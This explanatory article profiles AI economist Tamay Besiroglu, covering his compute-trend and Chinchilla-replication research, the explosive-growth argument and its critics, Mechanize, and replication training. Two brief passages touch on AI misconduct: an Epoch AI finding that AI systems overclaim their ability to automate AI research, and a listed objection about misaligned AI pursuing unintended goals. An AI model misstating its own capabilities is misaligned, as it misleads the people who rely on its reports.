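# Tamay Besiroglu (@tamaybes) on AI automation and explosive growth

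## Who Besiroglu is and what his compute research found

Tamay Besiroglu is an AI researcher who works on the economics of computing. He co-founded Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, and then Mechanize, a startup that aims for full automation, in which AI and robots do every job that people are now paid to do. On X, where he posts as @tamaybes, he announces papers, argues about growth and automation, and has spoken for Mechanize. His best-known claim is that AI able to replace human labour could bring explosive growth, meaning growth of world output about ten times as fast as in today's frontier economies. People who reject that forecast or fear the technology behind it still have a reason to read him, because he helped build the measurements they use in their arguments. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regards advanced AI as a threat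 to human survival, and the calculation in its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* starts from Epoch AI's data.

Besiroglu was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when his first widely used paper on computing trends came out in February 2022. He co-founded Epoch AI the same year, and in 2024 he still listed MIT's FutureTech group as a second affiliation. Epoch AI's stated purpose is to examine what drives AI and forecast its effects on the economy and society. He was its associate director when he explained his views on growth at length in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. In April 2025, according to Dyos's Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (2025), he announced on X that he was leaving to lead Mechanize, with his Epoch AI colleagues Ege Erdil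 and Matthew Barnett. In September 2026 Business Insider reported that Google had completed a deal to hire Mechanize's staff. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind from August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relayed the story.

### Training compute, scaling and reinforcement learning

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. For ordinary language models, it is roughly six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.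 DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Scaling means raising these quantities together. Researchers found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the quantities grow, so a developer can use small training runs to estimate how well a big one will perform. This relationship also makes compute a convenient measure for historians of the field. They can count the operations behind a program from the 1950s and one from last year on the same scale, whereas most tests of ability stop being informative within a few years because the newest models all pass them.

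AI models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards success. Developers relied much more heavily on RL from late 2024, around the time progress sped up on three of the four capability measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The greater use of RL made pretraining compute a poorer guide to a model's ability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Besiroglu's two main papers from 2024 cover only pretraining.

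### How fast compute grew

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) works out the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Besiroglu was the fourth of six authors. The team plotted compute against publication date on a logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line to each period, whose slope gives the doubling time. Up to 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 2010 and 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months, more than a fourfold increase each year. From late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, the team saw a separate group of very large corporate models. These used about a hundred times as much compute as their contemporaries, and their compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months.

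The first two findings have held up better than the third. The slower trend among the largest models rested on only 16 systems. Sevilla and colleagues had picked these by eye before finding a statistical rule that matched their choice, and they warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. Separating the largest models from the rest did help explain why earlier estimates differed so widely. Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems, while Lyzhov had estimated more than two years for the period after 2018. Both analyses fitted a single trend to what Sevilla and colleagues considered two groups of models.

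### Correcting the Chinchilla law

Knowing how much compute developers use leaves open what they get for it. The standard answer in 2022 came from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models to find out how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a bigger model and more text. They estimated the answer in three ways. The first two led to the ratio used for Chinchilla, about 20 tokens per parameter. For the third they fitted a formula to their results:

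$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, the model's average prediction error. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra error from having only N parameters, the third is the extra error from having only D tokens, and the exponents α and β set how quickly these errors shrink as N and D grow. With DeepMind's published constants, the formula gave an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the ratio DeepMind had used for its own model.

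Besiroglu was the first author of *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which he, Erdil, Barnett and Josh You tried to repeat the third estimate. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they extracted it from the graphics file of a scatter plot in the original paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They recovered data on 245 training runs this way and excluded five that used extremely little text for the model's size. They then refitted the formula using DeepMind's procedure.

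In the refit, the data exponent β is 0.37, compared with DeepMind's 0.28, and the irreducible error E is 1.82, compared with 1.69. The change in β matters because the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β/(α+β). With DeepMind's constants, that power is 0.454, so the amount of training text should grow faster than the model, and the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters rises as compute increases. With the refitted constants, the power is 0.513, so text and model size should grow at nearly the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

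Two mistakes spoiled the original fit. First, DeepMind's team averaged the errors over their training runs instead of adding them up, which made the total so small that the search program stopped before it reached the best constants. Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed this on Twitter after the first version of the replication appeared. The early stop also explained some suspiciously narrow error bars. DeepMind had given the range for the power in the last paragraph as 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. Second, DeepMind rounded β to 0.28 in the paper, while the comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, that difference inflates the data term by 13%.

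The replication supported DeepMind's practical advice but corrected the formula behind it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that the advice holds under a range of changes to the data and method. The advice remains imprecise for the largest models, though, because the refitted formula is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

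### Doing more with the same compute

The same formula is the starting point for the most cited of Besiroglu's measurements. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, asked how much less compute a newer training method needs to match the performance of an older one. Besiroglu and Anson Ho were joint first authors, of nine. They collected published results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and 231 of these, from 2012 to 2023, came with enough detail to use. In place of N and D they put "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the date of publication:

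$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

where Y is the year of the model and Y₀ a reference year. A model from 2022 thus counts as if it had more parameters and more text than an identical one from 2016, and the fit shows how much more. After comparing about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit, the authors concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ho and colleagues gave a wider range, a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Erdil and Besiroglu had found a similar rate, nine months, for image recognition in 2022.

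Growth in compute and gains in efficiency multiply. If developers double their compute every six months and the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, then in one year compute grows 4-fold and efficiency about 2.7-fold. Their product, "effective compute", grows almost elevenfold. Over ten years, these rates give a factor of about a million from compute and about 20,000 from efficiency. The published figures for 2014 to 2023 are one million and 22,000, which multiply to 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, slightly under two thirds of that comes from using more compute. In a separate calculation of how much each factor lowered the error, compute accounted for between 60% and 95% of the improvement.

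The factor of 22,000 is the least certain number in this calculation. Besiroglu and his co-authors pointed out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain even half as large, and that some innovations may help only in very large models. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, including Neil Thompson, a co-author of the original paper, later tested this experimentally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature left the total below a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 8 times as compute-efficient as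 its predecessor, the LSTM, at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one, and the gap kept widening with compute. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule together accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If they are right, the two factors in the sum above are not independent. Part of what looks like steady invention comes from a couple of old inventions that yield larger gains as developers use more compute, and efficiency would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. One weakness of their evidence is that they trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho nevertheless accepted the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he wrote that nearly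 all existing estimates, including his own, had been misleading because they credited new algorithms with gains that came from better data or larger scale. His best guess was still that efficiency, with post-training included, improved tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

### The trends in 2026

Epoch AI has continued the measurements since Besiroglu left. Its database had grown to more than 3,700 models by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The growth rates below come from that month's update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

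| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | about 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

The growth rate in the first row is close to the doubling every 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary models. It is roughly twice as fast as their trend for the largest models, which supports their suspicion that the slowdown was noise. The rows are also consistent with each other. Spending that rises 3.5-fold, on chips that deliver 49% more per dollar, buys about 5.2 times as much compute, though the two series start in different years.

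It is less clear whether the growth in the first row can continue. Part of it came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that this will stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because beyond that length a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. Besiroglu once concluded from this kind of analysis that "we won't be caught off-guard by highly capable models" that somebody had trained in secret for years. He wrote this in a comment reproduced on the forum site GreaterWrong, where he appears as Tamay. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the largest feasible run at the end of the decade would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. Growing from Grok 4 to that size would take a little under four years at the present rate and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

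These trends show how quickly compute is growing and what it costs, but not what AI will be able to do with it. The loss in the formulas above measures how well a model predicts text, and no value of it corresponds to being able to run a warehouse or audit a company. Besiroglu's economic argument also relies on the premise that AI will become a flexible substitute for human labour over a broad range of tasks, for which the compute data provide no evidence. Once that happens, he said in the Hear This Idea interview, "We can just buy more compute, run more AI systems", and the larger economy can pay for still more of both. Compute trends would then help estimate how fast this AI workforce could grow.

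Growth in compute also depends on growth in the economy. Training compute has been growing 5× a year while the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5×, and that gap cannot last. The leading developers can outpace chip sales for now because other users have most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that these developers may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Extending the 5× trend far into the 2030s therefore assumes an economy that grows much faster than today's or spends a far larger part of its output on computing.

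## The argument that automation would cause explosive growth

Besiroglu made his fullest case that such an economy is possible in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), written with first author Ege Erdil. They asked what would happen to world output if AI could do most or all of the work people do. They call growth explosive when real output in one year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes a rebound from a disaster. At 30% annual growth, the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

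### Why growth would accelerate

Economists commonly explain output by three inputs: capital (machines and buildings), labour and ideas. Capital is accumulable, meaning that a society can get more of it by spending output on it. Labour is not accumulable today, since parents decide how many children to have, but it more or less was for most of history, when more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. Besiroglu thinks this loop explains why growth accelerated over the centuries, and that its end explains why growth in rich countries has since been steady. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because people could then turn money into labour by buying computers.

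Ideas matter because any number of people can use the same one at once. Erdil and Besiroglu put this into two equations:

$$Y=AK^{\beta},\qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{-\phi}I_A^{\lambda}$$

Y is output and K is the stock of capital, which now includes the computers that do the work of people. A is productivity, the output the economy gets from given inputs, and it rises as ideas improve. The exponent β gives the returns to physical inputs. A second set of factories and workers can do whatever the first does, so doubling K should roughly double output, which makes β about 1. The second equation gives the growth rate of A over time t. I_A is spending on research, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

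Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the US economy, so any β above 0.68 is enough. If β is 1, doubling the physical inputs doubles output, and doubling research as well eventually makes the economy about 25% more productive, so output rises about 2.5-fold in all. Economists say an economy has increasing returns to scale when doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

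Suppose, as an invented example, that output Y starts at 1 and grows according to dY/dt = 0.1·Y^1.5. The first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. With an exponent of 1, every doubling would take 6.9 years. The equation gives infinite output after 20 years, so it must stop describing a real economy before then. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that the model does not specify where the acceleration ends.

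Growth in the example accelerates much faster than Bloom's estimate implies. Under the formula in the paper's appendix, with λ/φ at 0.32 and β and λ both at 1, the growth rate is proportional to about Y^0.24, so it rises by only 18% each time output doubles. Growth would then take about 120 years to rise from 3% to 30%. Besiroglu said in the same interview that increasing returns were the argument that moved him most. They support the claim that growth would accelerate, but explosive growth this century also requires a large jump in the growth rate when AI labour arrives.

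### A fast-growing workforce and a one-off gain

The paper's second argument supplies that jump, and does so without any new ideas at all. Erdil and Besiroglu hold productivity fixed and let investment build both ordinary capital and AI workers:

$$Y=AL^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$$

Here L counts human and digital workers together, K is other capital, and α, the weight of labour in production, is 0.7. If an AI worker costs c dollars and the economy invests a share s of its output, steady growth exceeds 30% when c is below s^(10/7) × $150,000. They estimated c at about $15,000, the price of enough 2023 hardware to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure they used for the human brain. At that price, an economy would need to invest about 20% of its output to reach 30% growth, which is an ordinary rate of investment.

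The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, which the authors consider possible, the economy would have to invest all of its output. At $100,000 per worker, which Besiroglu said in the interview might be low enough, it would have to invest about 75%. The calculation also leaves out robots, wear and obsolescence. If equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the required investment would double to 40% of output. However, the authors expected computing prices to keep falling, halving about every two and a half years.

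Their third argument doesn't require accelerating research or full automation. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost and people do the rest. Everyone can now work on the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. The gain in output depends on ρ, which measures how badly a shortage of one task holds back the others. More negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. If f is the share of tasks left to people, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). When f is 10% and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold.

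A hundredfold gain happens only once, so the growth rate depends on how long it takes. Growth would be about 30% a year if the gain took 17 years, and about 12% if it took 40. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the other two. It assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

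### Nine objections

Most of the paper covers reasons explosive growth might not happen even with capable AI. The authors rate how likely each is to block it, using "unlikely" for 10–33% and "very unlikely" for 1–10%.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation restricts the training or use of AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or another input that money cannot expand runs short | Unlikely |
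| Automation proceeds slowly | Unlikely |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or unreliability limits its use | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| New ideas become harder to find than current estimates suggest | Very unlikely |
| People insist on goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| Electricity, computers and other past inventions did not accelerate growth | Very unlikely |
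| Fundamental physical limits bind | Very unlikely |

These ratings are less reassuring when combined, because if the nine objections were independent, the chance that none succeeds would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that the objections are not independent, since AI clever enough to get around one obstacle could probably get around others.

The economist Matt Clancy, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks the obstacles together make explosive growth unlikely. He and Besiroglu debated the question in *The Great Inflection?*, published in Asterisk magazine in June 2023. They used a slightly different threshold of growth at ten times the last century's rate for at least a decade, which Clancy took to mean growth per person of about 20% a year. Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%, both assuming AI that can do most or all human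 tasks.

### Regulation

Governments could cap the size of training runs, keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals, or interpret copyright law so that developers lose access to data. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that governments could enforce a cap on training for some time, since runs above about 10²⁷ FLOP need conspicuous data centres, but they doubt it would hold for decades. Besiroglu told Clancy that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year, so hobbyists could afford today's largest runs in ten years and a ban would need surveillance on an unprecedented scale. The paper gives the historical example of Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country but failed because of smugglers and emigrants.

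That example is weaker than it first appears, because Britain used the machines freely at home and wanted to keep them from its rivals, whereas the rules in question would stop a country from using AI itself. Many of the rules on Clancy's list already exist, such as planning permission, clinical trials, and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. Falling training costs may help a hobbyist hide a training run, but they would not make it easy for a clinic to avoid a licensing board. Besiroglu replied that gains this large would create strong pressure to remove such rules, and that the people who profited from AI might come to shape regulation. Clancy pointed out that this assumed AI would be as powerful as Besiroglu expects. Besiroglu ended by saying that it was hard to be confident either way about regulation.

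### Bottlenecks in production

Clancy's central argument comes from a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing new technology requires many tasks and none can be skipped. If machines did half of the tasks instantly, the other half would still take as long as before. Retraining the displaced workers would double the staff on the remaining tasks, so progress would become only twice as fast. If machines instead take over 1% of tasks each year while each task gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2% a year. US growth stayed at about that rate in the twentieth century, despite a great deal of automation.

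Besiroglu objected that a bottleneck makes extra AI labour less valuable, but not worthless. He estimated that if AI could do 75% of tasks, a tenfold increase in digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs, and that chip factories could supply far more than a tenfold increase. He thought Clancy's argument held only if at least a quarter of all tasks stayed beyond AI's reach. Clancy replied that employers could in principle have multiplied dock cranes and calculating machines without limit too, and that the workers these replaced did move to other jobs, yet growth did not accelerate.

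Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each replaced a small piece of production and forced costly changes around it, while an AI with the full range of human abilities could take over many tasks at once. He added that computing power could partly replace the engineers' ingenuity that past automation depended on. AI would differ from past automation in these ways only if it were general enough to fit into existing workplaces, which Clancy doubts will happen quickly.

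Many of Clancy's other bottlenecks are physical. Crops need time to grow and diseases need time to progress, and a robot may have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice because the data come no faster. Besiroglu suggested replacing some tests with simulation and running experiments in parallel, for instance launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. According to the paper, people have built on only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable surface, so output could grow about 67-fold before land ran out, even with no gain in efficiency. That would allow about 16 years of growth at 30% a year, and the limits on energy would allow more.

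Erdil and Besiroglu first used the historical record to estimate a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth accelerated tenfold. They then lowered the figure substantially, partly because the possible bottlenecks they examined did not seem to limit growth. Clancy would find that search less reassuring, since he thinks the details that matter are mostly visible to people inside each industry. He also expects the sectors that AI transforms to become cheap and shrink as a share of GDP, so that total growth depends on the other sectors.

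### The pace of automation, and how confident the authors are

Clancy and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would require automation either to speed up greatly or to become complete. Besiroglu expects a fast transition because compute grows so quickly. He and Erdil looked at estimates in the literature of how much more training compute AI would need to go from having a noticeable economic effect to being capable of full automation. The largest plausible gap they found was a factor of ten billion, which they think developers would cross in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. If output grew 10,000-fold over 40 years, growth would average 26% a year, compared with 12% if it took 80 years.

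They add that growth would come late in the process. If the remaining human tasks hold everything else back, automating the last of them releases gains that have been building up for years. Bottlenecks would delay explosive growth and then intensify it, provided that AI eventually automates the last task. Clancy doubts that it will, because he sees compute as one constraint among many and thinks that solving old problems creates new ones.

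Besiroglu's stated confidence varied over 2023. He opened the debate at 65% and closed it by calling anything from 25% to 75% reasonable. In the paper, he and Erdil wrote that if AI can do most or all tasks, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they define as 33–66%. They called estimates below 20% unreasonably low. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary for general readers, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even".

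Some of these figures are probabilities of different things. The paper's introduction also gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will *both* happen by 2100, which should be less likely than growth given automation. Besiroglu's numbers in the debate are more consistent. He gave an 80% chance that the necessary AI arrives this century, which combined with his 65% implies a 52% chance of both.

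### What the GATE model adds

The 2023 paper took the rate of investment as given. *GATE* (2025), by Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Besiroglu and three Epoch AI colleagues, simulates the choice of how much to invest. Erdil started the project and Besiroglu coordinated it. In the simulation, investment buys compute, more compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Building too quickly raises costs. An imaginary planner chooses the path that gives a representative household the most valuable consumption over time.

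When Epoch AI announced *GATE* (2025), it reported growth at 2 to 20 times the recent 3% average during automation, and warned readers not to treat the results as precise predictions. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho wrote that growth could pass 20% with only 30% of tasks automated, and pass 30% with 50–70% automated. They then added uncertain investors, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who cannot change jobs. Growth still reached 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

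Even fairly tight bottlenecks did not prevent rapid growth in the simulations, which answers one version of Clancy's objection. The simulations cannot resolve his doubt about full automation, because the model assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task and leaves out the cost of robots. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model but warned that its predictions might be fragile because it uses one fixed number to represent the relationship between human and AI work. The model also omits AI-driven progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

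In the model's default results, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, while actual spending is still below $1 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little, but they concede that investors may see flaws that the model's builders missed. They consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

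At the other extreme, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. Even GATE's low end, growth of 6% instead of 3%, would make the economy about a third larger than otherwise after a decade. Most of this gap comes from disagreement about how much work AI will take over. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, the one-off formula above gives a 2% gain if less than 1% of tasks are automated at no cost. Someone could therefore accept both Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade and Besiroglu's argument about what full automation would do.

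### Wages and income

Besiroglu's company Mechanize put its potential market at what employers pay workers each year, about $18 trillion in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. For the world figure, Besiroglu gave $65–70 trillion in the Hear This Idea interview, and Potlogea and Ho use about $50 trillion.

None of these is the revenue a company would earn by automating the work. Suppose an AI system could do a job that pays $100,000 a year for $15,000. A sole supplier might charge close to $100,000, but competition between suppliers would push the price down towards $15,000, most of which would go on chips and electricity. The rest of the old wage would go to customers as lower prices or to employers as profit. Total spending on AI labour could still exceed today's wages if the economy grew enough, but the current wage bill does not show how much of that spending any one company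 would keep.

Besiroglu said in the interview that the same competition might eventually push wages down to the cost of running an AI worker, possibly below what a person needs to survive. Before then, wages could stay high because people doing the remaining tasks would have better technology and more capital to work with. In the long run he expects people to live on income from capital, such as shares in data centres and chip factories, and that income could be very large in a much bigger economy.

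This answer works for people who own capital. Besiroglu acknowledged that richer people already get a larger share of their income from capital and that inequality could therefore rise. Someone with no savings would depend on the state or on other people's generosity, and growth models do not show whether either would provide enough. GATE cannot show this either, because it does not calculate wages and its one representative household receives all the benefits of growth.

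### What economic data can test

US growth in 2026 is still in single digits. That is evidence against GATE's default path, but hardly against the 2023 argument, which concerns AI that can replace people in nearly all work. Productivity and labour's share of national income are more useful early signs. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should rise faster and labour's share should eventually fall. Neither change would be conclusive, since an investment boom can raise growth while companies are still building data centres, and labour's share can fall because profits rise for unrelated reasons. A high labour share would not rule out automation either, because human work can become more valuable when it is the bottleneck.

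Clancy proposed that he and Besiroglu meet again once GDP per person has tripled. That would take 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

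## The case for automating all work, and for doing it soon

The growth models don't specify which work AI will take over first or how developers will make it capable of that work. Besiroglu thinks AI will be most valuable in ordinary jobs across the economy, and that the next step towards automating them is reinforcement learning on huge numbers of simulated tasks. He also thinks full automation will come whether or not any particular company works on it. He has made this case mostly with Erdil and Barnett, his co-founders at Mechanize.

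### Ordinary work or research

Many people in the industry expect AI to change the world mainly by doing research. They picture a "country of geniuses in a data center" that makes discoveries very quickly. Some also expect a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms, letting the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms again.

Besiroglu rejected this picture in April 2025, when he and Erdil gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that talking about an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. A data centre full of geniuses would likewise have to wait for factories, supply chains and customers to catch up.

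The fullest written version of the argument is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Erdil and Barnett wrote without Besiroglu. They note that US output per hour grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private and public research each accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, or about a fifth of the growth between them, while investment in machines and buildings accounted for about half. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so they argue that a developer looking for revenue should automate ordinary work.

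This accounting probably understates research's contribution, because research made many of those machines worth buying. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research caused all productivity growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, extra research spending would raise output only about half as much as the same proportional increase in labour. They also call Bloom's assumption unsupported, which is awkward for them because Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 growth model used Bloom's estimate.

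Their case against a software-only singularity is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, a fixed supply of one input caps output, however much of the other is added. One estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If that figure also held for researchers and computing, and the two had equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would speed research up only about fivefold. At 1 or above there would be no such cap. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

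Besiroglu gave Patel indirect evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Algorithms for ordinary software have improved by roughly 30% a year, about as fast as hardware, and progress in AI algorithms sped up when developers began scaling compute. Most important inventions also come from companies with many chips. Patel answered with a survey in which AI researchers guessed that they would still make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of the compute. Erdil pointed out that a single researcher short of chips still benefits from everyone else's experiments. Besiroglu conceded that the data on this question were "really quite poor".

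Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. An AI that could handle the laboratory work, equipment and coordination in the other tasks could also do most other jobs. However, medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers.

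### AI research in 2026

The best evidence on this comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

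METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

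These findings count against the order that Erdil and Barnett predicted, because AI is already speeding up AI research while people still do most ordinary jobs. They are weaker evidence about the bottleneck, because a doubling is well below the fivefold ceiling in the example above, and METR did not observe what happens when research effort multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed.

Helping researchers is also different from replacing them. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered the question *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

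AI research might be automated first anyway, for a commercial reason. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that AI companies will put their best people on improving the skills that speed up their own research. For a year or two, their models would be much worse at unrelated work than they could be, and automation would reach teachers and novelists later and more abruptly. If that is right, broad automation could still produce most of AI's economic value, but with less of the gradual warning that Erdil and Barnett expect.

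### How soon

Patel asked both men when AI would be able to replace a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045, if that meant everything people can do remotely. Besiroglu told Patel to "shade Ege's predictions by five years or by 20%", which puts his date at about 2040. Full automation would come later, since it also requires robots for physical work. This forecast is slow for someone who was starting a company to automate everything, and many people in San Francisco expected such systems by 2030 or earlier.

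He supported it with a rough count. Over the previous decade, developers had increased training compute by nine or ten factors of ten, and AI had gained about one major ability for every three: first playing complex games, then using language, then abstract reasoning and coding. Automating remote work might require several more abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as people do. But he thought compute could grow by only three or four more factors of ten before AI consumed a sizeable share of world output. At the present rate of fivefold growth a year, four would take less than six years.

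Three past abilities are weak evidence for a rate, and someone who picked different milestones would get a different date. But Besiroglu did say what would change his mind, such as a model that could finish a newly released video game without having seen any guides to it, or OpenAI earning $500 billion in revenue. He thought $100 billion was fairly likely and would not have been very surprised by it.

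Revenue may reach those two figures in quick succession. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year. At that pace, going from $100 billion to $500 billion would take 14 to 18 months.

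### Replication training

In June 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil published *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, which sets out Mechanize's proposal for teaching models to stay coherent over long projects. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from such varied text that it could attempt tasks nobody had specifically trained it for. They expect reinforcement learning (RL) to give models the same ability once developers train them in thousands of different environments, meaning simulated tasks or workplaces with automatic scoring.

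Writing that many tasks from scratch would be impractical, so they propose making them out of existing software, which they call replication training. Suppose the model has to replicate a small program that encrypts files. The developer gives the model a detailed specification of what the program does and keeps the original as a reference. The model writes its own version. A test system then runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs, so nobody has to read the code or judge its quality. If the outputs match, the model gets a reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make the choices that led to success more likely.

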